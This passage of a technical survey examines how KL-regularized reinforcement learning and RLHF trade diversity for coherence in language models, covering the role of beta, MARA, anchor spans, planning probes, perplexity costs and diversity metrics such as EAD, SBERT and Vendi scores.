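| β = 0.1 | 89.0% | 10.9% | 0.04% | 0.003% | 99.96% | 8.2 : 1 |
| β = 0.01 | 99.998% | 0.0015% | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 100% | 66,000 : 1 |

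As $\beta$ falls, nearly all the gain in coherence comes before the rarer good response disappears. At $\beta = 0.1$, the two bad responses are almost gone, while the rarer good one is still slightly more common than under the reference model. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.01 raises the average reward only from 0.99 to 1.00 but removes the rarer good response almost completely.

The rarer response gains probability at first and then loses it because, as $\beta$ falls, a response gains only while its reward exceeds the current average:

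$$\frac{d \log \pi^*(y)}{d(1/\beta)} = r(y) - \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r]$$

The average reward starts at 0.47, so a response with a reward of 0.9 gains probability at first. As $\beta$ falls, the average passes 0.9 at a $\beta$ of about 0.3, and below that the response loses probability to the one with a reward of 1.0.

This order depends on the rewards. Here the two good responses differ by 0.1, while the worse of them scores 0.7 higher than the rambling one. If the reward model separated good responses from each other as sharply as it separated good from bad, variety would start to fall at the same time as incoherence. The 0.1 gap could have a trivial cause, such as raters slightly preferring familiar text.

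### From raters' preferences to probabilities

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward gap of 0.1 means that 52.5% of raters prefer the common response and 47.5% prefer the rarer one. At $\beta = 0.01$, the trained model almost never produces the rarer response, even though nearly half of raters prefer it.

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, analyze this effect as a voting problem. If a share $p$ of raters prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$, the optimum gives

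$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

They report that $\beta$ is typically between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the odds among raters to a power between 10 and 100. With equal reference probabilities and $\beta = 0.1$, an 80–20 split becomes 99.9999% to 0.0001%. At $\beta = 0.05$, one of the values OpenAI used for summaries, a 60–40 split becomes about 3,300 to 1. Only $\beta = 1$ would reproduce the raters' proportions.

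Whether a model should reproduce disagreement among raters depends on its cause. If 20% of raters sincerely hold another opinion, training the model to the optimum erases that opinion. If those raters misread the question, ignoring them improves the model, a benefit Slocum and colleagues compare to that of a majority vote. A reward model trained on pooled comparisons cannot distinguish the two cases.

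### How the penalty protects coherence

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) begins with training without a KL penalty, where the objective is the average reward alone. A model maximizes this objective by putting all its probability on the highest-scoring sequence. If several sequences tie for the top score, any division of probability among them is equally good. Neither a perfect reward model nor perfect exploration would help preserve diversity, because the objective gives no extra reward for spreading probability over several good answers.

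Korbak and colleagues cite earlier work on translation, summarization, story writing, dialogue and code in which maximizing a reward made text less fluent and less varied. An optimum that puts all probability on a single sequence explains only the loss of variety, since that sequence could be fluent. Text becomes less fluent when the reward model scores bad writing highly, as happened with OpenAI's most heavily optimized summaries.

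The penalty guards against such mistakes because the formula multiplies by the reference probability. Suppose a garbled response is one ten-billionth as probable as a normal one under the reference model. For the two to be equally probable after training, the garbled response's reward must be higher by $\beta \log 10^{10}$, or about $23\beta$. That is 23 points at $\beta = 1$, 2.3 at $\beta = 0.1$ and only 0.23 at $\beta = 0.01$. The reward therefore improves coherence by reducing bad text that the reference model tends to write, and the penalty helps by limiting how much the probability of other bad text rises when the reward model overrates it.

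Korbak and colleagues view this as a form of Bayesian updating. The reference model is the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ is the evidence, and the optimum is the posterior. Training with the penalty moves the model toward the posterior instead of toward a single best answer, which they think explains how RLHF keeps the original model's fluency and diversity. They acknowledge that this view gives little guidance on choosing $\beta$, and the worked example shows how much the result depends on it.

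Splitting the penalty in two shows which part of it protects coherence:

$$-\beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta H(\pi) + \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)]$$

The entropy $H(\pi)$ favours variety of any kind, including nonsense. The other term favours text that is probable under the reference model. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) kept the entropy term but dropped the reference model. With OPT-1.3B, a small model from Meta, perplexity rose to about 2,343, compared with about 7 under the ordinary penalty. They measured perplexity on the model's own outputs, so it reflects how uncertain the model's predictions were at each step.

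The likely reason is that nonsensical strings vastly outnumber sensible ones. OPT's vocabulary of 50,272 tokens allows about $10^{225}$ different strings of 48 tokens, and even if each nonsensical string has a minute probability, together they can outweigh the sensible ones. Llama-2-7B, a larger model, was affected much less, with a perplexity of 7.15 compared with 5.48. To fix the method, Xiao and colleagues brought the reference model back for text to which it assigns a low probability.

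Korbak and colleagues credit the KL penalty with preserving diversity, while Slocum and colleagues blame it for reducing diversity. Both papers use the same formula, but they compare the result with different baselines. Korbak and colleagues compare it with training without a penalty, which preserves less variety than training with a small one. Slocum and colleagues compare it with a model that reproduces the proportions of raters' preferences, which would preserve much more.

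### When the optimum itself is narrow

Developers might hope that better optimization would cure the loss of variety. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that it often cannot, because the objective's best solution is already narrow. They compare two responses at the optimum, where $Z$ cancels:

$$\log \frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1) - r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

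If the two responses have equal reference probabilities, the ratio of their probabilities grows exponentially with the difference in their rewards. With $\beta = 0.001$, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as commonly used, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the higher-reward response more than $10^{43}$ times as probable as the other. Replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus leads to the same problem.

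If the two responses have equal rewards, the reward term vanishes and their probability ratio stays the same as in the reference model. This is the usual case in RLVR, where every correct answer earns a reward of 1. If one correct answer was 15 times as common as another, it remains 15 times as common whatever the value of $\beta$, though both gain probability as wrong answers lose it. The optimum therefore concentrates on one correct answer only if the reference model already strongly favoured it.

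If both the rewards and the reference probabilities differ, $\beta$ decides which response wins. The two are equally probable only when

$$\beta = \frac{r(y_2) - r(y_1)}{\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}$$

In a simulation with 100 possible outputs, one peak had a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05 under the reference model, and the other had 1.0 and −5.95. By the formula, the more probable peak should switch at $\beta \approx 0.132$. In the simulation, the common peak was more probable at $\beta = 0.15$, and the rarer, higher-reward peak was more probable at $\beta = 0.10$. Tuning $\beta$ therefore tends to change which peak dominates, and the two are balanced only near a particular value.

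### Forward KL

The usual penalty, called reverse KL, averages over the responses of the model in training. Forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, averages over those of the reference model. It becomes very large if the trained model almost never writes something that the reference model writes often, so researchers have hoped that it would preserve variety. GX-Chen and colleagues show that using it as the penalty gives a different optimum:

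$$\pi^*_{\text{fwd}}(y) = \frac{\beta\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - r(y)}$$

The constant $\Lambda$ is larger than the highest reward and makes the probabilities sum to 1. This form holds when the reference model can produce a response with the highest reward. Two responses with equal rewards again keep the probability ratio they had under the reference model, and a small $\beta$ again favours the top-scoring response.

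In the worked example, forward KL at $\beta = 0.1$ gives the four responses probabilities of 85.9%, 7.4%, 4.8% and 1.9%. The rarer good response is less likely than under reverse KL, and bad text is far more likely. At $\beta = 0.01$, the rarer response keeps a probability of about 1%, compared with 0.0015% under reverse KL. Forward KL therefore makes the most extreme collapse less severe, but the common response is still about 100 times as likely as the rarer one.

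### Changing the reward to keep several good answers

The condition for equal probability also suggests a remedy, which GX-Chen and colleagues call mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA). The developer sets a threshold $\tau$ for a good response. Among the sampled responses that reach it, the program picks the one with the highest reference probability as an anchor, $z$. It then replaces the reward of every response that reaches the threshold:

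$$\bar{r}(y) = r(z) + \beta \big(\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(z) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big) \qquad \text{if } r(y) \ge \tau$$

Responses below the threshold keep their original reward. The bonus for a rare response exactly offsets its low reference probability, so the good responses become equally probable at the optimum. In the worked example, with $\tau = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the common response is the anchor and the rarer one's reward rises from 0.9 to 1.11. These two good responses then have a probability of about 50% each, and the two bad responses together have less than 0.03%.

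In the clearest test, Qwen2.5-3B, an Alibaba model, had to pick 1 or 2 at random and received a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. Under ordinary training with a KL penalty, the model collapsed to a single number in all but one of the runs, usually to 1, which the original model was already more likely to produce. With MARA, the model learned the format in many runs and produced the two numbers almost equally often.

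The results on creative requests are less decisive. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B against a reward model and sampled ten responses to each test prompt. The table compares MARA with RLOO, a standard reinforcement learning method.

| | Starting model | RLOO | MARA, reverse KL | MARA, forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score from a separate reward model | 1.17 | 1.28 | 1.45 | 1.60 |
| Variety of short phrases | 0.413 | 0.514 | 0.543 | 0.568 |
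| Variety of meaning | 0.220 | 0.192 | 0.186 | 0.193 |
| Distinct kinds of response, out of ten | 4.01 | 3.88 | 4.14 | 4.62 |

MARA with forward KL did best on three of the four measures. The version with reverse KL produced only 0.26 more kinds of response than RLOO, about one standard error. Neither version recovered the starting model's variety of meaning. Ordinary training had barely reduced the number of distinct kinds of response, so MARA had little collapse to repair in this test.

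In drug design, where variety is useful, MARA's gains were modest. Limited to 10,000 reward evaluations, MARA found an average of 6,834 unique high-scoring molecules on one task, while the existing method, REINVENT, found 6,569. On a second task, MARA found 5,635 and REINVENT found 5,433. Broader measures of structural variety were about the same for both methods.

MARA also weakens a safeguard, because it cancels the reference model's effect above the threshold. Training would then aim to make a strange response that the reward model overrates as likely as a normal good one. This matters little when a program can verify the answer, but it could make outputs less coherent when the reward model is unreliable on unusual text.

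### Where real training departs from the optimum

The formula describes the result of perfect training. Real training starts at the reference model and stops after a limited number of updates, usually long before the most extreme ratios appear. The RLOO model above still gave nearly four kinds of response in ten samples. According to Xiao and colleagues, early stopping reduces the bias but cannot remove it, because the target distribution is itself biased.

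The program may also be optimizing a slightly different objective from the intended one. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) examined common ways of estimating the KL penalty from samples. An estimate can be correct on average and still push the parameters in the wrong direction. For example, if the program puts the simplest estimate directly into the training loss, the estimate has zero average effect on the parameters. GRPO, a widely used algorithm for RLVR, puts a different estimate in the loss, which also departs from the intended objective. Two training runs with the same $\beta$ can therefore be optimizing toward different distributions if they handle the penalty differently.

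Training can also make a model's outputs less varied than they would be at the optimum. In the test with 1 and 2, both answers earned the same reward, so the optimum would have kept the original model's ratio between their probabilities. But in nearly every run the model settled on one number, and in some runs it was the one the original model favoured less.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation based on how the probabilities change during training. For a simple model that chooses among a fixed set of outcomes and maximizes expected reward,

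$$\frac{d}{dt} \log \frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

Here $p_i$ is the current probability of outcome $i$, and $a_i$ is its advantage, meaning its reward minus the current average. Suppose two correct answers with probabilities 0.30 and 0.10 earn a reward of 1, and everything else earns 0. The average reward is 0.4, so both correct answers have an advantage of 0.6. The push is 0.18 on the common answer and 0.06 on the rarer one, so the ratio of their probabilities grows even though their rewards are equal. The effect slows as wrong answers disappear and the advantages shrink. Sinha and colleagues call the collapse inevitable, but their theorem covers only maximizing expected reward, with no KL penalty. A KL penalty pulls the ratio back towards the reference model's, though only weakly when $\beta$ is small.

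Another cause is that a model may be unable to represent the optimum. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a toy example with three-token sequences drawn from a vocabulary of three tokens, where a sequence is valid if its first and last tokens match. Nine of the 27 possible sequences are valid, and with a small $\beta$ the optimum keeps all nine in their original proportions. But the trained model chose each token based only on the one before it, so it could not directly match the last token to the first. The easiest way for it to be correct was to repeat one memorized answer. At $\beta = 0.2$ it put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token, and at $\beta = 0.1$ it put 97% on just one of them. Large language models are far more flexible, but Dymetman found that even a toy model able to represent the optimum could collapse at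 small $\beta$ under ordinary gradient training.

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) separates these causes using the probability that two samples from a model are identical. In the worked example, this probability is 30% under the reference model and 80% at the optimum for $\beta = 0.1$. This increase comes from the objective, so it would remain even with unlimited data and perfect training. Any further increase in a trained model comes from limited data, limited model flexibility or imperfect optimization. Raising $\beta$ makes the optimum less extreme but does not necessarily correct those errors. In one RLHF experiment, a stronger KL penalty did not restore diversity.

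## Why more predictable text holds together better, and the cost in predicting other text

A model that gives unsuitable tokens less probability draws fewer of them, and over a long text a small difference per token adds up. Suppose each token has a probability $\epsilon$ of derailing the text, for example by changing the detective's name, and one such slip ruins the whole. A text of $n$ tokens then derails with probability

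$$P(\text{derailed}) = 1 - (1 - \epsilon)^n$$

Reducing $\epsilon$ from 0.001 to 0.0001 cuts the share of 1,000-token responses that derail from about 63% to about 10%. It also raises the length at which half of all responses have derailed from about 690 tokens to about 6,900.

The formula assumes that every token carries the same risk, that errors are independent and that the model never recovers from one. None of these assumptions holds for real text. A badly chosen adjective rarely ruins a story, and a model that has written a wrong sum can correct it in the next sentence. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) therefore counts an error as fatal only once the model has committed to a wrong meaning and cannot return to the intended one.

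*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that the simple formula must be wrong because multi-page outputs do hold together. It proposes that a text has $k$ key tokens with an error rate $e_{\text{key}}$, while the other tokens have a much lower rate, $e_{\text{non}}$:

$$P(\text{intact}) = (1 - e_{\text{key}})^k\,(1 - e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

Suppose a 1,000-token text has 50 key tokens, each with a 1% chance of derailing it, and the other tokens carry no risk. The text derails 39% of the time, about the same as if the total risk were spread evenly across all its tokens. But if a 2,000-token text has only 60 key tokens, it derails 45% of the time, compared with 63% if the risk had doubled along with the length.

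Errors can also lead to more errors. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a number for each word in a list, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns it had made a mistake in more than half of the runs. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, that would have taken 69 turns. The researchers then replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, even those with over 200 billion parameters.

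Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have made them less prone to continuing a pattern, but the experiment also removed their earlier reasoning from the history, which could have had the same effect. The task was arithmetic and the training was not RLHF, but the result suggests another way reinforcement learning could make text more coherent. A model that trains on its own outputs, including its mistakes, can learn to recover from them without its distribution becoming narrower.

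### Text that the model itself can predict

Li and colleagues give the fullest account of how narrowing could produce coherence. They compared base models from two families, Llama 2 and OLMo, with three tuned counterparts: Llama 2 Chat, Tülu 2 and a tuned OLMo. Meta trained Llama 2 Chat with reward models and reinforcement learning, while Tülu 2 and most likely the tuned OLMo were trained with DPO, so the results reflect post-training as a whole.

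The researchers measured how much probability each model gave to its top choice for the next token. The average was nearly 0.9 when a tuned model continued its own text, and well below 0.7 for base models, whether the text was their own or a person's. On human writing, the tuned models were slightly less certain than the base models. Less varied text does not fully explain the tuned models' confidence in their own writing. When the sampling settings led the 70-billion-parameter tuned and base models to produce a similar variety of phrases, the base model was still less confident, even on text it had written by always taking the most probable token.

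Li and colleagues next looked for signs of planning in the models' hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model computes at each token. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict tokens one, two or three places beyond the next one from the hidden states of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models. The probes were more accurate for the tuned model than for the base model. But the researchers acknowledge that future tokens are easier for a probe to predict when the text itself is more predictable. Three tokens is also only part of a phrase, so this experiment provides little evidence about whether a model plans a whole response.

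### Anchor spans

The evidence for something like an outline comes from repeated sampling. Li and colleagues sampled 100 responses to each of 80 short prompts. They used nucleus sampling at 0.9 for the tuned models and 0.7 for the base models, so that both had roughly the same variety of short phrases. On average, the most common ten-token string for a prompt still appeared in 60% of the tuned model's responses. About a quarter of the responses shared a string of 25 tokens, roughly a sentence.

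The researchers lined up the 100 responses with MAFFT, a program biologists use to compare DNA and protein sequences, to see where the shared passages fell. They defined an anchor span as a passage of at least 30 characters that appears at the same place in at least 20% of the lined-up responses. When they asked for the main differences between Python and JavaScript, nearly all the tuned model's responses contained several long anchor spans, word for word and in the same order, with more varied text in between. The 70-billion-parameter base model's responses to a question about gene editing had no anchor spans. The tuned models' responses overlapped most near the beginning and the end.

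Li and colleagues suggest that these passages serve as an implicit outline, and that the model writes from one to the next. They reason that planning requires some control over what comes later. Suppose a story has two possible endings, worth 1.0 and 0.4. A model that can reliably reach the better ending gets 1.0, while one that is equally likely to reach either averages 0.7. The second model also cannot plant the right clue in the opening paragraph, because the ending is not yet settled.

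A language model generates text by random sampling, so it can make its later text reliable only by concentrating probability on a few continuations. Li and colleagues think training encourages this because repeating passages that have already earned a high reward is safer than trying new ones. They conclude that a model that pursues goals must be largely able to predict its own output.

### Whether predictability causes the coherence

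Anchor spans show only that the responses are predictable, and Li and colleagues hypothesize that this predictability makes them coherent. Li and colleagues did not measure coherence or remove the anchor spans to see whether the rest of the response became less coherent. Some of the spans may just be habits, such as an opening that restates the question.

Changing the sampling settings gives more direct evidence, because it alters how predictable the text is without changing the model. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, tested models on science and mathematics questions that required reasoning. With a temperature of 0.6 and nucleus sampling at 0.9, the base model Llama-3-70B got 78.0% right and the tuned version 78.5%. With sampling from the full distribution at a temperature of 1, the base model fell to 63.5% and the tuned one only to 75.9%. So at this size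 the tuned model's lead came almost entirely from giving less probability to harmful tokens, and a stricter sampler kept the base model from choosing them nearly as well. The pattern was less clear in smaller models. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 54.0% to 37.0% and its tuned version from 63.0% to 50.5%, so the tuned version was ahead even under the stricter settings. The test counts right answers, which depend on coherent reasoning but are not a measure of it.

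This supports the link between predictable tokens and fewer errors, but it doesn't explain why a hundred responses to one prompt should resemble each other. Suppose a model chooses one of 1,000 plots at random in its opening lines and then keeps to it. The choice adds about 10 bits of entropy, or 0.01 bits per token in a 1,000-token story. Each story can be coherent even though the samples differ widely. Coherence requires the later parts of a text to fit the earlier parts, whereas anchor spans show that the prompt already determines much of the text.

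Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, offer a different explanation for the similarity. They sampled responses from Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 Chat 7B to 434 controversial questions and 50 open-ended ones. Information found only in the base model's responses was usually unhelpful. The tuned model's responses were also much longer, and one often covered points spread over several of the base model's. If every response covers all the main points, the responses will have much in common. Anchor spans could therefore result partly from completeness, although that doesn't explain why the wording is identical.

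Lake and colleagues also tested how much prompting alone could achieve. They gave the base model general instructions and three example questions with good answers, and had GPT-4 rate the responses from 1 to 5. They measured similarity as the share of word stems that two responses to the same question have in common.

| | Clarity | Similarity between responses |
|---|---|---|
| Controversial questions: base model | 3.29 | 0.17 |
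| Base model with examples | 4.72 | 0.23 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 4.94 | 0.36 |
| Open-ended questions: base model | 3.80 | 0.11 |
| Base model with examples | 4.88 | 0.24 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 5.00 | 0.34 |

On both sets of questions, the examples closed nearly nine tenths of the gap in clarity between the base model and Llama 2 Chat. They closed only about a third of the gap in similarity on the controversial questions and a little over half on the open-ended ones. Most of the gain in clarity was therefore possible without the full increase in similarity. The comparison is less clear than it looks, because clarity was close to its maximum, which leaves little room to see further gains, and because the tuned model's longer responses would share more words anyway.

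With more help, the base model came close to imitating Llama 2 Chat. Lake and colleagues gave it a summary of the tuned model's answer and examples of its style, then took the most similar of five attempts. The similarity was 0.33 on open-ended questions and 0.31 on controversial ones, compared with 0.34 and 0.36 between two of the tuned model's own responses. This shows that the base model can already produce such text, but the summary supplied the content, and using the base model's best attempt favoured it in the comparison. The researchers tested no model larger than 7 billion parameters.

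An experiment by Yang and colleagues also supports this. They measured the branching factor, the exponential of the average entropy per token, which is roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step. Tuned models typically had a branching factor two to five times lower than their base models, and at the start of a response it could be 1.2 instead of 12. The researchers then had the base model Llama-3-70B write, with a small tuned model supplying a word whenever the base model gave no word a high probability. The tuned model supplied most of its words early in the response, and the base model's branching factor fell quickly. A few conventional opening words, such as "Sure", may therefore be enough to make a base model's text more predictable.

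The branching factor also tends to fall as a text gets longer, in both base and tuned models, even after a prompt of random characters, where there is nothing to plan. Replacing the start of a response with random tokens made the branching factor jump, but it fell again as the model continued. A model becomes more predictable partly because its earlier text narrows what can follow, so a falling branching factor is not by itself evidence that the model is following an outline.

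Yang and colleagues interpret another result as evidence that models commit to a path. They cut off a reasoning model's answers after 25 or 200 tokens and sampled new continuations. Accuracy fell, and it fell more after the cut at 200 tokens. This is hard to interpret because, if the sampling settings are the same, a new continuation comes from the same distribution as the original and should be just as accurate on average.

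### How far ahead models plan

If tuned models follow an outline, their hidden states should contain information about text well beyond the next few words. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that probes could predict features of a response from hidden states at the prompt, before the model had written anything. These features included the response's length, the number of reasoning steps and the choice of characters in a story. But a probe may only pick up what the prompt implies, since a request for a detailed essay usually leads to a long response.

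Rhyme offers a cleaner test, because the last word of a line constrains the words before it. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work in which Claude 3.5 Haiku had to write a line that rhymed with "grab it". The model represented "rabbit" and "habit" internally before it began the line, and suppressing "rabbit" made it end the line with "habit" instead. Nainani and colleagues gave the same task to the tuned version of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. It also ended its line with "habit", but it improvised the rhyme, since the internal features for that word affected the output only when the model reached it.

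The same researchers compared Gemma's base and tuned versions on short programming tasks that the tuned version could solve. The tuned version sometimes planned and sometimes improvised, even within one task. The base model did just as well where the tuned version had improvised and less well where it had planned, though the base model still planned. Tuning therefore seems to have improved an ability the base model already had. This is the most direct comparison of planning before and after post-training, but it covers only one small model and planning a few tokens ahead in code.

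Larger models do not all plan in the same way. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) could read the coming rhyme from hidden states at the end of the first line in the largest models of three families. To test whether the models used this information, they swapped in the hidden state from a couplet with a different rhyme. The swap changed the rhyme in up to 63% of attempts in Gemma-3-27B, but had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B because these models kept attending to the word they had to rhyme with. Finding information about future text in a model therefore does not prove that the model uses it.

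*What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, on rhymes and question answering. In ordinary text, models appear to plan only a short distance ahead. In Ma and Rui's tests, probes for the token eight places ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies. *ParaScopes* (2025) found that at paragraph breaks, Llama 3.2 3B carried information comparable to seeing the next 5 to 10 tokens, with only weak evidence of a longer outline. These results don't rule out the outlines that Li and colleagues propose, but no experiment has yet found one inside a model.

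### The cost in predicting other text

Concentrating a model's probability on fewer words makes its own text easier for it to predict and human text harder. Suppose writers follow a certain phrase with one of three words, in 50%, 30% and 20% of cases. A model that matches these proportions has a perplexity of 2.8 on both human text and its own. If training changes the model's probabilities to 90%, 8% and 2%, its perplexity falls to 1.5 on its own text but rises to 4.9 on human text.

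*Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) explains why a real model's writing quality can diverge from how well it predicts text. Perplexity measures only prediction of existing text and doesn't capture the errors that build up when a model continues from its own output, so a model can write better even as its perplexity gets worse.

Li and colleagues measured perplexity on nine collections of text, including Wikipedia, general web pages, scientific papers, recent BBC news, instructions and conversations with chat assistants. The tuned models did worse than their base models on all nine, even the assistant conversations. The researchers then trained both kinds of model further on each collection, and the tuned models still did worse. If a change in style had merely hidden the ability to predict text, this extra training should have restored it more easily.

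The loss goes beyond overconfidence, because tuning also worsened the models' ranking of possible tokens. Lowering the temperature would sharpen a model's probabilities without changing that ranking. In a test where models had to supply the last word of a story passage, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model was right 68% of the time and the tuned version 57%. At 70 billion parameters, the gap in accuracy was only about one percentage point, but the tuned model ranked more wrong words above the right one, an average of 8.6 compared with the base model's 6.2.

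Later measurements confirm the loss but show that it varies with the text. *BehaviorBox* (2025) reports that perplexity rose by more than 4 points for Llama-7B-Chat and by nearly 3 for a version of OLMo-7B trained with DPO. But the tuned models were better at predicting conversational phrases and common expressions such as "have a word with".

The problem persists in more recent models. Yuan, Shao and Li (2025), in *Information Capacity*, scored models by how well their predictions could compress text, relative to the computation they used. Post-training lowered the scores, and the recent models with more elaborate post-training lost more. The score of ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B fell from 0.1763 to 0.1600. Since its architecture did not change, this means the average token took about 3.2 bits to encode, up from 2.6, and perplexity rose by about half, from 6.1 to 9.2. Yuan and colleagues blame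 advanced reinforcement learning, but they did not test the training stages separately.

Sui (2026), in *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*, gives less direct evidence from fiction. Sui gave each model the start of a published short story, had it write the next sentence, and compared how surprising that sentence and the author's were to the model. On stories from the *New Yorker*, the author's sentence was about 2.2 times as surprising as the model's own for the base version of Gemma-3-4B and 3.9 times for the tuned version. The ratio was higher after tuning in most model families, but not for Llama-3.1-8B or Mistral-Small-24B. It can rise because the model's own writing becomes more predictable, human writing becomes less predictable to the model, or both.

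Sui also found that more surprising sentences went with slightly higher scores from an automated judge of writing quality. The correlations were only about 0.07 for human sentences and 0.11 for the models' sentences. These results don't support the idea that making fiction more predictable improves it, even if doing so prevents some errors.

Li and colleagues argue that a model of fixed size must trade off predicting text against acting well, because prediction requires keeping track of every way a document might continue, while acting well requires settling on one. They suggest that a system could use a base model for prediction and a tuned model for action. But a single model could in principle do both, by narrowing its distribution only when it is answering a request. The Seed-OSS models are weak evidence that this is possible. Their developers released one base model that had seen instruction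 data during pretraining and one that had not, and Yuan and colleagues' scores for the two differ by only 0.00005, or about 0.002 bits per token. Learning from instructions therefore barely affected prediction while the model was still training to predict ordinary text. The much larger loss came with post-training, which normally doesn't require the model to keep predicting ordinary text.

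## How much variety is lost in wording, ideas and opinions

A model that concentrates its probability on fewer next tokens should write responses that are more alike. The measured loss of variety depends on whether one compares wording, meaning or opinions, and on whether poor responses are counted.

### Measuring variety

Suppose a model gives three replies to a user who has quarrelled with a sister:

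- A: "You should call your sister tonight."
- B: "Phone your sister this evening."
- C: "You should not call your sister tonight."

A and B give the same advice in different words, while A and C give opposite advice in almost the same words.

The simplest measures count n-grams, which are runs of n words. A and B together contain 11 words, of which 9 are different, a share of 0.82. A and C together contain 13 words, of which 7 are different, a share of 0.54. This share falls as texts get longer, because common words recur. Expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD) correct for length by dividing the number of different n-grams, $N$, by the number that random draws would produce:

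$$\mathrm{EAD} = \frac{N}{V\left[1 - \left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{C}\right]}$$

Here $C$ is the total number of n-grams and $V$ is the size of the vocabulary.

A sentence-embedding model such as Sentence-BERT (SBERT) turns each response into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity is 1 for lists that point in the same direction and near 0 for unrelated texts, and the diversity score is 1 minus the average similarity. A and B would get a low score. A and C probably would too, because they share a topic and differ only by a "not".

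Natural language inference (NLI) models judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A diversity score based on these judgments rises when responses contradict each other and falls when one follows from another. By this measure, A and C are the more varied pair.

The Vendi score estimates how many different responses a set effectively contains. It starts from a table of the similarities between all $n$ responses, divides every entry by $n$, and takes the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of the result, which sum to 1:

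$$\mathrm{VS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big)$$

Ten identical responses have a Vendi score of 1, and ten unrelated ones have a score of 10. If nine are identical and the tenth is unrelated to them, the score is 1.4. The score depends on the similarity measure, so one built on embeddings would also not reflect the difference between A and C.

Each of these measures can apply to many responses to one prompt, or to one response to each of many prompts. If a model tells one story every time it is asked for a story about a dragon, and another every time it is asked for one about a lighthouse, it has no variety for either prompt, but the two stories may have nothing in common.

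### A controlled comparison

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues ran the first controlled comparison of SFT and RLHF on these measures in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2024). They fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA 7B base model on the Reddit summaries from OpenAI's summarization project. To make the RLHF model, they trained a reward model on that project's human comparisons and used it to train the SFT model further with reinforcement learning, with $\beta$ set to 0.05. Any difference between the two models comes from these later stages. Each model wrote 16 summaries of each of 500 posts at a temperature of 1.

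When the models wrote several summaries of the same post, the RLHF model's summaries varied much less than the SFT model's in both wording (EAD) and meaning (SBERT). Across summaries of different posts, the RLHF model's were only slightly less varied. The NLI scores did not differ meaningfully in either case. Kirk and colleagues also tried best-of-16 sampling, using the same reward model to pick the best of 16 summaries from the SFT model. Across posts, the chosen summaries were at least about as varied in wording and meaning as ordinary SFT summaries, so the reward model alone doesn't explain the small drop in variety under RLHF.

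The researchers repeated the experiment with five sizes of Meta's OPT models. The table gives the scores for the largest, with 6.7 billion parameters.

| | One post: SFT | One post: RLHF | Across posts: SFT | Across posts: RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording (EAD) | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Meaning (SBERT) | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Logic (NLI) | 0.06 | −1.54 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

If all 16 summaries of a post were identical, EAD would be about 1/16, or 0.06. The RLHF model's EAD was 0.07, so it was writing almost the same summary every time. Its NLI score for one post also fell sharply, unlike LLaMA's. Near-copies would have this effect, because a sentence always follows from itself.

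The largest OPT model's outputs for different posts were as varied after RLHF as after SFT. The smallest model, with 125 million parameters, produced less varied outputs after RLHF, and its SBERT score fell from 0.73 to 0.63. The evidence that RLHF makes a model write similar text for different prompts is therefore much weaker than the evidence that it makes a model repeat itself on one prompt.

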